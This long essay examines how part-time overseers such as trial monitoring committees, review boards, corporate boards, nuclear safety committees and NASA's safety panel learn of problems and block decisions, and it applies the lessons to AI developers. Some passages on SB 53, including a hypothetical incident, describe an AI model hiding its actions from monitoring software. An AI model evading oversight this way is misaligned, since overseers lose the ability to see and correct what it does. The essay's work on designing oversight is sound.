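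One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the committee's concern public within hours. AstraZeneca replied that it had used a cutoff date chosen in advance. On March 25, it published a new figure of 76%, based on 190 cases.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what the company had left out. Twice as many people in the trial received the vaccine as received the placebo. An effectiveness of 79% therefore implies that about 42 of the first 141 cases were in vaccinated people, and 76% implies about 62 of the 190. Of the 49 additional cases, about 20 were in vaccinated people and 29 in the placebo group. If the vaccine had no effect, the vaccinated group would have had about 58 additional cases instead of 20, so its effectiveness among these cases was about 65%. With so few cases, the drop could be due to chance, and the overall figure fell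 by only three points. Still, the committee had recognized within a day that the announcement was incomplete, which outsiders could not have known.

Unusually, the committee had been set up by the government institute, so it could also write to someone other than AstraZeneca. A committee appointed by a drug company normally reports to the company in confidence, and the public might not have heard about the same letter for months, if at all. The episode shows that a committee with direct access to data can get a misleading claim corrected quickly. It is weaker evidence on whether such a committee could stop a trial that its sponsor wanted to continue.

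The US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance recommends keeping interim comparisons between trial groups confidential from the sponsor and the investigators. It also advises sponsors to have a statistician with no other role in the trial prepare the monitoring committee's reports. In February 2024, the agency published a draft revision that discusses newer uses of these committees, such as in trials whose design changes as results come in. Such guidance is not binding, and US regulations require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who can't give consent.

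Direct access to data has its own limits. The sponsor normally designs the trial and decides what to measure, so the committee may not learn of a side effect that nobody asked patients about. The sponsor also usually pays the statistician.

### Five kinds of access, ranked

The table ranks five kinds of access by how much each is likely to help a part-time overseer. The order is a judgment based on a few cases and would differ in some fields.

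| Rank | Access | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct data | Trends and comparisons that management hasn't noticed or mentioned | Anything that nobody measures |
| 2 | Confidential contact with employees | Doubts, shortcuts and tests left out of the file | Problems that employees don't recognize or are afraid to discuss |
| 3 | Documents on request | Past decisions, recurring faults and broken promises | Anything that nobody wrote down or the overseer doesn't think to request |
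| 4 | Site visits | Visible damage and differences between paperwork and practice | What happens in other rooms and on other days |
| 5 | Briefings | Management's plans and reasons | Whatever management omits or doesn't know |

Briefings come last because management chooses the subject and the evidence. Managers can pass on a mistake in good faith, as at Davis-Besse, or leave things out, as Meta did with the outside board that reviews its content decisions. Briefings are still useful because members learn what management is planning and get claims to check.

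Site visits rank fairly low because they are short and management usually knows when the visitors are coming. They would rank higher if overseers could arrive unannounced. Their value also depends on timing: a day at Davis-Besse during an outage would have been more useful than a week while the reactor was running. Visits are less useful at a software company, where there may be little to see except people at computers.

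Documents cover the weeks between visits, but the right to choose which ones to read is worth much more than the right to receive whatever the company sends. Suppose a plant has 12,000 maintenance records and 1% of them reveal a serious lapse. If the overseer picks 300 at random, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be a bad record. At 15 minutes each, a consultant could read them in 75 hours, which would cost about $20,000 at the Diablo Canyon rate. If management picks the 300, the overseer may see none of the bad ones.

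Employees can tell an overseer which records to request. Before the Davis-Besse nuclear plant restarted, federal inspectors interviewed staff to check the company's surveys of whether they felt free to raise safety concerns. The inspectors spoke with 39 randomly chosen employees below management level, drawn from every department, and with 20 supervisors and managers (NRC, 2004). In November 2003, one of the company's surveys found that several important departments had become more negative since March. The NRC, which had the power to keep the plant shut, refused to close an item on its restart checklist until it understood why.

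Random interviews are good at finding widely shared concerns. If one employee in ten knew about a problem and was willing to mention it, 39 interviews would have a 98% chance of reaching at least one such employee. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 32%. An overseer therefore also needs a confidential reporting channel that employees know about. At Diablo Canyon, an employee took a problem with fire-protection testing to the federal regulator, and the safety committee heard about it from the inspectors. Employees also need protection from retaliation, because a manager of a small team may be able to guess who made a confidential report.

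Direct access to data comes first because the overseer doesn't have to wait for someone to decide that a result is worth reporting. At a software developer, an overseer could have a login to the system that stores every test result, including those from abandoned tests, and count the tests before reading management's summary. But someone must still be able to interpret the data, and it covers only what the organization measures. Staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant tracked how much cooling water was leaking from unknown sources, and by October 2001 the rate was rising. An overseer could have seen from the figures that something was wrong, but someone still had to look at the reactor's lid to find the cavity.

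## Which decisions and incidents reach the overseer

An overseer can block a decision only if it learns of the decision in time. An analyst with a login to a company's test results might find problems unprompted, but most part-time overseers look at a matter only when something alerts them to it.

A decision or incident can reach the overseer in three ways. A fixed gate is a step that nobody may take without the overseer's review, such as enrolling a study's first patient or launching a product. A reporting threshold requires management to tell the overseer about any event that meets a set definition. In a referral, someone with a concern, such as a nurse, an engineer or a research subject, takes it to the overseer.

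| Trigger | Who sets it off | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gate | Management, by asking for approval | Risky work happens before the gate or after it |
| Reporting threshold | Management, by deciding that an event is serious enough | The people being watched judge their own events |
| Referral | Anyone with a concern | Nobody comes forward |

### Risky work before the gate

Requiring approval before a study starts suits medical research because most of the danger to subjects begins when the first one joins, and a board can read the plan before then. An AI model can do harm months before its launch, and an overseer who reviews only launches has no say over what happens in that time. The company's staff may use the model for their own work, the model may get around the company's monitoring, or thieves may copy it.

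California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, partly deals with this problem. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they review their risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use one extensively inside the company. Extensive internal use is therefore subject to its own review, but the company chooses who does it and can choose managers.

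A gate can also come too early. Before a company trains a model, there is nothing to test, so an overseer would have to rely on predictions of what the model will be able to do. Each extra gate adds to the members' caseload.

### Research after approval

Research review boards must approve a study before it starts and check it again while it runs, which is called continuing review. Shortly before its 1998 report, the HHS Office of Inspector General examined trials of four experimental medical devices and found failings in the boards' oversight of all four. Researchers had implanted one device in three times as many people as the board had approved, started a study without making the required changes to its consent form, and continued a project for six weeks after its board had suspended it.

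Four trials are too few to show how common such failings were, but they do show that a veto achieves little if nobody checks what happens next. Suppose a board approves 50 implants and the researchers carry out ten a month, reaching the limit after five months. If the board waits for the annual report, it finds out when 120 people have the device, 70 more than it allowed. Monthly shipping records from the manufacturer could have revealed the excess in the sixth month. Similarly, a board that suspends a study and then waits for the investigators' next report can't tell whether they have stopped.

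The boards that inspectors visited for the 1998 report did little checking of this kind. One board member said he looked through the summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if none had. Officials at all six academic centers said they had seldom visited a research site in the past year.

Outsiders didn't give review boards the information they lacked. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a researcher a warning letter, it typically didn't tell the review board. Sponsors did report adverse events, but with too little context. A report that one patient had a stroke means little to a board that doesn't know how many patients are in the trial or how many of those on the placebo also had strokes.

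Professional associations objected that more active checking could damage trust between boards and researchers. The inspectors replied that trust was vital but not enough. The objection has some merit, since researchers who fear their board may tell it less, but light supervision had not kept the investigators in the device trials to what their boards approved.

### What changed after 1998

Two years later, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000) reported that review boards had two new sources of information. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) now required data monitoring committees to share summary information with the boards, and the FDA had begun telling boards when it found misconduct by researchers.

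Enforcement had also increased. NIH's oversight office investigated one institution on site between April 1997 and May 1998. In the next 22 months it visited ten and reviewed documents from more than 140 others. It made seven institutions suspend some or all of their federally funded research. The FDA's routine inspections of boards rose from 213 in fiscal year 1997 to 336 in 1999.

One of the NIH investigations began with a referral, after researchers repeatedly contacted people who had refused to join a study and some of those people complained. Investigators then found that the board, which was supposed to protect them, had never reviewed the study's recruitment procedures, including a document on how to persuade reluctant people.

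Continuing review had barely improved, however, and boards still knew little about what happened during studies. Seventeen federal agencies shared the core rules, and all of them had to agree to any change. The 2000 report tracked what happened to the earlier recommendations but did not inspect the boards again, so it is better evidence about the rules than about the boards' work.

The rise in inspections did not last. By GAO's count, the FDA's yearly average from 2010 to 2021 was well under half the 1999 figure. Limiting the yearly review to riskier studies should have freed some time for boards, but it is hard to say whether they now know more about the studies they have approved, because there is no federal measure of how well boards protect people.

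### When management judges what is serious

A reporting threshold can cover the time between gates, but the person who decides whether an event meets it usually works for management. At Davis-Besse, engineers treated a series of faults as minor while acid ate into the reactor's lid.

Suppose a company has 200 incidents a year, scores each from 1 to 10 for seriousness, and tells its directors about those that score 7 or more. Accurate scoring would put 20 incidents at 7 or above, eight of them at exactly 7. If engineers score everything one point too low, the directors hear about only 12, although nobody has concealed a record. An analyst who rereads a random 30 of the other 188 incidents has about a 76% chance of finding at least one of the eight that should have been reported.

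Definitions based on plain facts give managers less room to argue. It is easier to dispute whether a failure was "serious" than whether the monitoring system was off for more than an hour. But such definitions also catch many harmless events, and review boards in the 1990s learned little from their boxes of adverse-event reports.

SB 53 has the opposite problem. Companies must report critical safety incidents, but the law defines these narrowly. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.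 This definition may work for a state agency that wants to hear only about emergencies, but directors who want to prevent emergencies also need to hear about near misses.

### When nobody refers

Referrals can bring in problems that no definition anticipated, but only if someone notices the problem, knows that the overseer exists and thinks a report is worth the trouble. Most US hospital ethics services get few cases, even though almost anyone involved can call on them. An overseer who receives no referrals can't tell whether there are no problems or no one is willing to raise them.

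Random interviews can help to distinguish the two, as can a few mandatory reviews for the most serious cases. For example, a hospital could require a consultation before doctors stop life support against a family's wishes, while leaving other cases to referral.

### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a Delaware court ruling, let their main claim proceed. At that stage, a court generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling's account of the board comes from the stockholders' complaint and the documents they obtained from Boeing.

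The stockholders alleged that the board had no formal process for overseeing airplane safety. From 2011 to August 2019 the board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general. A director who retired in 2011 had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Several airlines, by contrast, had board committees for safety.

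On the claims against the directors, Zurn ruled only that the stockholders had alleged enough to show that a majority of them faced a substantial likelihood of liability, both for failing to set up a reporting system for airplane safety and for ignoring a warning sign. The claim against Boeing's officers failed because the stockholders hadn't shown that the board was unable to pursue it. The directors stressed in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the court had seen only a partial record. The two sides agreed in November 2021 to settle for a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and changes to its governance, so the allegations never went to trial.

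A later ruling by Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, describes the system Boeing built after the settlement. A new safety committee of independent directors met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Management was supposed to tell directors about significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. The committee met within a day and twice more the following week, and it arranged for some members to join a factory inspection on January 18.

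The directors heard about the blowout quickly, but nobody could have warned them of its cause through the same channel. Factory workers had removed four bolts to open the plug for a repair, then closed it without putting them back. They did not record the removal, and nobody inspected the work.

The directors had received more general warnings. A 2023 compliance report said that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps at about the same rate as in 2021, despite new training. In December 2023, four weeks before the door plug blew off, an update to the safety committee showed that employees had made fewer reports through Boeing's Speak Up program than in the previous year. The drop could have meant fewer problems, or that people were less willing to report them.

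Stockholders sued again, with 95 pages of allegations about reports the board had received. They argued that nearly all of these reports were red flags. The directors' lawyers argued that the term loses its meaning if it applies to everything. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026, finding that many of the reports described ordinary business risks, problems management was already working on, or matters unrelated to the missing bolts.

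The dismissal doesn't establish that the directors oversaw the factory well, because the legal test was whether they had acted in bad faith. Boeing had once had no regular channel to its board, if the earlier allegations were right, but it now had one that carried a great deal of information. The directors still had to work out which of the many continuing problems could bring down a plane. A federal audit finished two months after the blowout listed 97 alleged breaches of the rules at Boeing and its main fuselage supplier.

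### Reports that companies owe to the state

A law that makes companies report incidents to the government can give their directors a second account of an incident. Managers may play down an incident in a board paper, but doing so in a legally required report is riskier. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

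California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows only 72 hours. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call this a marked departure from California's law. Both states require developers to notify a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

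The company's own overseers may never see these reports. The incident-reporting part of SB 53 does not require that directors receive a copy. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's annual summary, due from January 2027, will combine the incidents and leave out companies' names. In New York, the Department of Financial Services can pass reports to other government bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department will publish its own annual report from 2028.

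California requires one kind of report to reach directors. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the official summary of the law, describes an anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company must share these employees' disclosures, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused of wrongdoing in a disclosure. It doesn't have to share them with a separate body such as Anthropic's trust.

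An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who can read the full incident log might find events that managers wrongly left below the threshold. But a yearly audit could reach an incident many months late, and directors would need to see the auditor's detailed findings to learn much from the audit. California had considered requiring audits from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general, but the bill's backers dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

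Even without a better law, directors can tell management to send them every state report when it goes to the state. They can also ask for the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers in California must send to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Both documents already exist, so copying them to directors takes almost no work.

### An incident between two meetings

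Suppose an AI company's directors meet on day 0 and again on day 91. On day 10, engineers discover that a model in ordinary internal use has been hiding some of its actions from the monitoring software. Managers apply a fix and keep their plan to release the model on day 30. The table shows when the directors would hear of the incident through each channel, if managers take all the time they are allowed and New York's 72-hour limit runs from discovery.

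| How the directors hear | Latest day | Relative to the release |
|---|---|---|
| A company rule to tell them within 24 hours | 11 | 19 days before |
| A copy of the report to New York | 13 | 17 days before |
| Their own analyst, who reads the incident log weekly | 17 | 13 days before |
| A copy of the report to California | 25 | 5 days before |
| Papers sent a week before the next meeting | 84 | 54 days after |
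| The quarterly summary of employees' disclosures | 91 | 61 days after |

The directors will receive copies of the state reports only if managers accept that the event was a critical safety incident. Under California's definition, managers would have to conclude that the model's deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Managers who believe their fix worked may well decide that the deception showed no such increase. If the company's 24-hour rule uses the same definition, the directors won't receive that warning either. Before the release, they would then hear of the incident only from their analyst, or from an engineer worried enough to call one of them.

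## What makes a power to block usable

Directors who hear of a dangerous incident 13 days before a release still need to be able to stop the release. Their ability to do so depends on whether it goes ahead if they do nothing, what losses a delay causes and who bears them, how others can override their decision, and whether an outside authority will enforce it.

### The parts of a block

When work has to wait for approval, management must persuade the overseer, and a member who is still confused can ask another question. But if work goes ahead unless someone objects, the overseer has to build a case against it before the deadline, with fewer facts than management has. The choice between these defaults matters more to part-time members than to a full-time regulator, because part-time members are often absent, short of time or unsure.

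A block is easier to keep up when the delay hurts the people who can end it. Suppose overseers hold back a product until the company's engineers rerun a test that takes a week. If the company loses money every day, it has good reason to run the test promptly. OpenAI, for example, probably bears most of the harm from the delays its safety committee has requested. But if the delay keeps sick people from a treatment, management can wait for the patients to complain, and the overseers may give in first.

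A court or a minister can legally set aside the overseers' decision. Managers can override it in practice by replacing the overseers, taking the proposal to another body or describing the work as something the rules don't cover. Pressure from staff and investors can also undo a decision, as happened after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023. Overseers make mistakes, so there should be some way to override them. It does the least damage when only someone outside management can use it, and has to do so openly and give reasons.

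Part-time members also can't stay on site to make sure management obeys a block. If management ignores one, they need a funder, a regulator or a court that will find out and is willing to act.

### US research rules

The Code of Federal Regulations makes a review board's approval a condition of federal research money. A university gives the government a written assurance that it will follow the rules, then certifies that a board has approved each study. Researchers can't begin until the funding agency has received that certification, so a board blocks a study even if it just never reviews it.

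Once the study begins, work continues unless the board suspends or ends its approval, so the board has to notice a reason to act. It must promptly report any suspension to the investigator, university officials and the head of the federal department, so the funder knows and can stop paying. Researchers can still ignore a suspension, and in one device trial they did so for six weeks.

University officials can't approve a study that the board has refused. This keeps a dean from pushing through a dangerous project, but it also means nobody at the university can overrule the board when it turns down a good study.

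The head of a federal department can get around a board in two ways. One is to waive the rules for particular research, normally after publishing a notice that explains why. The other, which attracts less attention, is to decide that an activity falls outside the rules, a question on which the department head has the final say. The definition of research already excludes public health surveillance and some intelligence and defense work. Neither route is open to the university managers whom the board checks.

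Since 2020, a study at several US institutions has usually needed the approval of only one board. The funding agency chooses that board or accepts one that the lead institution proposes. A single refusal can now stop a study at 40 hospitals, but if the board misses a danger, the other hospitals' boards no longer get a chance to catch it.

### Licence Condition 13 in Britain

British nuclear operators must consult a nuclear safety committee but don't have to follow its advice. Licence Condition 13 of the standard nuclear site licence requires each operator to set up the committee and ask its advice on certain matters, such as the plant modifications most important to safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out the full condition in a March 2026 guide for inspectors.

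The committee must have at least seven members, five of whom must attend each meeting. At least one of those five must be independent, meaning they get nothing from the company except their fees as a member. The other four can be the operator's employees.

The operator can reject any of the committee's advice, but if it intends to, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. ONR receives a full record of every meeting within 14 days. It approves the committee's terms of reference and can refuse individual members, so management can't quietly narrow the committee's job or fill it with people who know little about reactors. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists directions, consents and approvals among the regulator's own powers under the licence.

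ONR does not want these committees to have a veto. Its inspectors check that no operator requires its committee to agree to, endorse or approve anything, because this could undermine the committee's advisory role. One advantage is that executives can't excuse a bad decision by pointing to the committee's approval. The committee can still call a safety case inadequate and recommend that the operator reject it.

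The operator must notify ONR when it rejects the committee's advice, meaning any comment that could not be ignored without risking serious harm to nuclear safety or a breach of the licence. It can reject lesser points without reporting them, which spares ONR many small disputes. But if the committee records a real danger as a lesser point, ONR will learn of it only by reading the minutes closely.

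The condition also lets an operator arrange a faster route for urgent safety proposals, which addresses the complaint that a committee is too slow for an emergency. ONR must approve the route in advance, and commercial convenience doesn't count as urgency. When using the route, the operator consults as many committee members as it can reach, tells ONR, and brings the matter to a proper meeting as soon as possible.

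A rule like this might have helped at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, because it would have required the operator to send the regulator a record of the July 1999 meeting at which its review board heard the mistaken explanation for the rust. But federal inspectors already knew about the clogged filters and didn't understand what the clogging meant, so they might have misread the minutes too. ONR warns its inspectors that a company can follow the condition without having an effective committee.

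### The Texas Advance Directives Act

In Texas, a hospital committee's decision can release doctors from the duty to provide life-sustaining treatment. The state's Advance Directives Act covers patients who can't make or communicate decisions. If the family or the patient's written directive calls for life-sustaining treatment and the attending doctor refuses, the hospital's ethics or medical committee must review the refusal. The doctor can't sit on the committee for that case. If the committee agrees that the treatment is medically inappropriate, the doctor and hospital must try to transfer the patient to someone willing to provide it. After 25 days they no longer have to provide it themselves, although they must normally continue artificial feeding and hydration.

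The current rules come from the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to advance directives, do-not-resuscitate orders* (House Bill 3162), which took effect in September 2023. Treatment continues if the committee does nothing, because the 25 days begin only after the committee has decided and the family has received written notice. The 25 days can start even later if the patient first needs a breathing or feeding tube that would make another hospital more likely to accept the transfer.

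Since the 2023 changes, families get seven days' notice of the meeting instead of 48 hours, and 25 days after the decision instead of ten. The shortest possible process therefore takes about 32 days instead of 12, unless the family agrees to meet sooner. During that time, the hospital has to provide intensive care that its doctors consider wrong, and the patient may be in pain. The patient must pay for any transfer.

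The committee can block the doctor, who needs its agreement to end treatment by this route. Critics worry more about cases where the committee sides with the doctor. A court can extend the 25 days, but only if it finds a reasonable expectation that a willing provider will be found in the extra time. The act does not let the family use that hearing to argue that the committee was wrong about the medicine. Because the hospital runs the committee, critics say families don't get due process, the constitutional right to a fair hearing.

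A Texas appeals court gave this argument some support in 2020, in the case of Tinslee Lewis, a baby on a ventilator at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth. The court ordered the hospital to continue treatment during her mother's lawsuit because it thought the mother would probably be able to show a violation of due process. The ruling dealt with the older version of the law and didn't settle whether that version was constitutional.

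The amendments address part of the criticism. A family can now bring a lawyer or an outside doctor to the meeting, respond to the evidence and get written reasons for the decision. The family and the treating doctors must leave before the committee deliberates. The committee cannot judge the patient's quality of life, and it can consider an existing disability only if the disability is relevant to whether the treatment is medically appropriate.

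The Texas Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade group, defends the new law in *End-of-Life Care in Texas Hospitals* as the result of eight months of negotiations, and argues that it strengthens patients' rights and protects health workers. Hospitals have an obvious interest in the law, but they also have a serious argument for it. A doctor who believes a treatment only causes suffering has a reason not to give it indefinitely, and the transfer period lets the family look for a doctor who disagrees.

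However, the changes don't give the family a decision-maker from outside the hospital. A panel of doctors from other hospitals could probably review a case within the 25 days without much extra delay. Hospitals must now report information about these reviews to the state, according to Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting 2024* (2025). Data on how often the committees disagree with the doctor would be especially useful.

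### NASA's safety panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel can advise NASA but can't delay a launch. In 2003, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew, the accident investigators and Congress criticized the panel's lack of influence. FlightGlobal reported that all nine members and two consultants then resigned. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that this would free NASA and Congress to reshape the panel.

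One member called resigning the "honorable thing", while others were frustrated that NASA hadn't taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough, according to spacetoday.net's *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003). The next month, a dozen former members, including three who had just resigned, claimed that NASA had dismissed or forced out members who argued with it about shuttle safety (*Former ASAP members criticize shuttle funding*, 2003). They had their own reputations to defend, but if their claim was true, NASA could get around unwelcome advice by replacing its advisers.

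Resigning together is one of the strongest actions open to members without a veto, but these members resigned after the accident. A public resignation before a launch, over a particular danger, might have stopped it. But the panel would then have lost both its access to NASA and everything its members had learned, so they could hardly have used the threat more than once.

NASA then rebuilt the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. NASA's charter for the panel provided for four full meetings a year and the equivalent of three full-time staff, at an estimated $555,000 a year. The money came from NASA's safety office, so the agency kept control of the budget. Under a 2005 law, the panel submits its reports, such as its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), to Congress as well as to NASA, so members of Congress can ask NASA why it hasn't followed the panel's advice.

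In February 2026, NASA's safety panel called the plan for the Artemis III mission "high risk". The mission was to make the first crewed moon landing since 1972. It would have relied on refueling in space, a new lander and new spacesuits, none of which had yet flown on such a mission, according to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. Two days after the panel's report came out, NASA announced that Artemis III would test docking with the landers in Earth orbit instead of landing on the moon, according to CBS News.

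The panel probably deserves only part of the credit for this. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in a NASA statement that the agency was "already on the path to implementing change" before the report. The Space Review pointed out that neither lander would have been ready for a crewed landing in 2027, the year NASA wanted to fly. An agency also can't redesign a moon mission in two days. But the panel had raised many of the same concerns in earlier years, so it may have influenced the decision well before the report.

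*NASA Makes a “Course Correction” for the Artemis Program* reports that Representative Brian Babin, who chairs the House committee that oversees NASA, asked how the agency would address the panel's "recurring findings".

The panel has since turned to Artemis IV, now the first planned landing. In October 2026 it announced that it would soon formally recommend that NASA re-examine the mission, according to Smith's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). NASA requires one uncrewed test, in which the lander must touch down and restart its engine but need not return to lunar orbit. One panel member said they had been told that fueling a landing would take 22 launches. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it would take six to eight. The panel can put this disagreement on the public record, but it would need the company's engineering data to settle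 it. NASA still plans to land in 2028 and can go ahead whatever the panel recommends.

| Design | If the overseer does nothing | Who bears the cost of delay | Who can override | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research board | A new study waits | Researchers, sponsors and future patients | The head of a federal department | Federal funding agencies |
| UK nuclear safety committee | The operator still needs to consult it, then decides | Mostly the operator | The operator, after telling ONR why | ONR |
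| Texas hospital committee | Treatment continues | The hospital, and a patient in pain | A court can extend treatment | Courts |
| NASA's safety panel | NASA goes ahead | Mostly NASA and its contractors | NASA | Congress, through hearings and budgets |

The British committees and the NASA panel can only advise, but the British committees are backed by a full-time regulator that can act before the work begins. The NASA panel can turn to Congress, but Congress usually takes months to hold a hearing or change a budget, and many of its members want a moon landing soon. A data monitoring committee also only advises, but it has some leverage because it sees results that the sponsor can't.

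### How often overseers refuse

Research review boards rarely seem to refuse a study outright, although national figures are scarce. Coast IRB, the board that approved the fictitious device, rejected only one proposal in five years. *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (UCCS, 2026) reports that the University of Colorado's Colorado Springs campus approved 195 new applications. Its breakdown lists 3% of applications as withdrawn and has no category for refusals. Only 3% went to the full board, and 67% were exempt from most of the rules.

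Boards can stop a study without disapproving it. The University of Pennsylvania's *IRB Determination Guidance* (2023) reserves disapproval for research that the board can't see a way to fix. If a study needs substantial changes, the board tables it and considers the researchers' response at a later meeting. If the researchers then abandon the study, it has been blocked as effectively as if the board had disapproved it, but a count of refusals won't include it.

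Required changes are far more common. In an early survey by Gray and colleagues, described in a book from National Academies Press, boards changed 50% of projects or asked for more information, and approved 44% as submitted. Data were missing for the rest. Boards differed greatly, with 14% modifying every study and 22% modifying no more than a third. Consent forms and procedures accounted for the largest share of changes. The 1998 survey for the National Institutes of Health found a similar share after full-board reviews.

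Many requested changes have little to do with safety. In data from 2010 to 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) returned more than 80% of new submissions for corrections before the board reviewed them. UCSF found that many submissions were incomplete or had badly formatted consent forms.

Company boards also seldom vote against management. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) draws on uncensored minutes of 402 board and committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies partly or wholly owned by the state. The minutes cover one year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and record 1,422 decisions and 1,037 updates. Boards disagreed at least partly with the chief executive in 2.5% of votes, though the study's abstract gives 3.3%. Management offered directors more than one option on only about 1% of issues.

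Counting only their votes understates how active the directors were. They asked for more information on 8% of issues and took initiative of their own on 8.1%, such as revising the terms of a lease. Because the average meeting covered about six items, the share of meetings with such activity was much higher. In 63% of meetings, the board did at least one of these things or didn't vote in line with the chief executive.

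In at least two cases, the board clearly forced the chief executive out, though public records don't show it. A board that hardly ever votes against its chief executive can therefore still use its strongest power, dismissal.

The companies were unusual because government ministers appointed their directors, who received only $185 to $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach think relations between boards and chief executives are probably similar elsewhere, since interview studies describe much the same behavior. The minutes also leave out what directors and chief executives said to each other outside the boardroom.

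### What few refusals can mean

An overseer might refuse very few proposals because its members defer to management, or because managers know which ones the members would object to and fix or drop them in advance.

Good oversight can reduce refusals by discouraging teams from proposing unsafe launches. In a variation on the earlier example of a hundred launches, the overseer still blocks the 60% of unsafe launches and 5% of safe ones that its check flags, but each team now knows whether its product is safe. A team loses 3 points by preparing a proposal and gains 5 if the product launches, whether or not it is safe. An unsafe product has a 40% chance of approval, so the expected gain from submitting it is 2 points, less than the 3 lost in preparing the proposal, and the team drops it. A safe product has a 95% chance, which makes the expected gain 4.75 points, so the team submits it.

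The ten unsafe launches are no longer submitted for review. The overseer approves 85.5 safe launches on average, for a total value of 85.5 before the cost of preparing proposals, up from a total value of 65.5 when unsafe proposals kept coming in. But the overseer now blocks only safe products, and managers can truthfully complain that every refusal is a mistake. If the overseer responds by ignoring the flags, submitting an unsafe product becomes worthwhile again, and the unsafe proposals return.

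The number of refusals can't separate this overseer from one that approves everything out of habit. Other evidence can:

| Evidence | If members defer | If managers adapt in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Early drafts and abandoned proposals | Few safety changes before submission | Many changes, made with the overseer's standards in mind |
| Realistic test proposals with serious flaws | The overseer approves most of them | The overseer catches most of them |
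| Accidents in approved work | The file often contained a warning | The file seldom contained a warning |
| Reviews after the overseer gains its own staff | More refusals and required changes | Little change, because most files were already sound |

Test proposals are probably the quickest of these, and federal investigators sent one for their fictitious device to three review boards. A company could give its safety committee five flawed proposals over two years without revealing that they were tests, and have someone ready to stop any that the committee approved. A committee that catches 60% of such flaws has only about a 1% chance of approving all five, while one that catches 5% has a 77% chance.

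Drafts and withdrawals are easier to study, but someone has to ask why a team changed its plan. A manager may drop a product because it was dangerous, because the money ran out or because the review was taking too long. Federal rules already require research boards to keep minutes that record votes and the reasons for requiring changes or refusing a study. Researchers could compare these minutes with the original applications to see how much of the boards' work protects subjects.

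### Blocking too much

Overseers may also refuse or delay too many good proposals. Everyone can see who approved a study that kills a volunteer, but the people who would have benefited from a delayed treatment may never know about the delay. Federal regulators suspended research at Johns Hopkins after a volunteer's death, but a board faces no comparable penalty for being slow.

In the launch example, blocking makes sense only when the chance that a launch is unsafe is above one in six, or about 17%. An overseer who gets full blame for harm but feels only a fifth of the benefit of a good launch would prefer to block whenever the risk is above about 4%. That overseer would refuse launches with a risk between about 4% and 17%, even though they are worth approving.

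Some evidence fits this worry. In the 1998 survey, many research boards gave low-risk studies a stricter review than the rules required. When federal agencies revised the rules in the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), they stated that they wanted to reduce burden and delay for investigators. The university boards that GAO interviewed took about 15 weeks longer than the independent ones to reach final approval.

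A delay that long could lead to many deaths. Suppose a new treatment will save 1,000 lives a year, and each week of review postpones its use by a week. The 15-week difference between those boards would then mean about 290 lives lost, far more than most trials put at risk. But few studies lead to such a treatment, and researchers can often use the waiting time to hire staff or negotiate contracts, so this example doesn't show how often delay leads to deaths.

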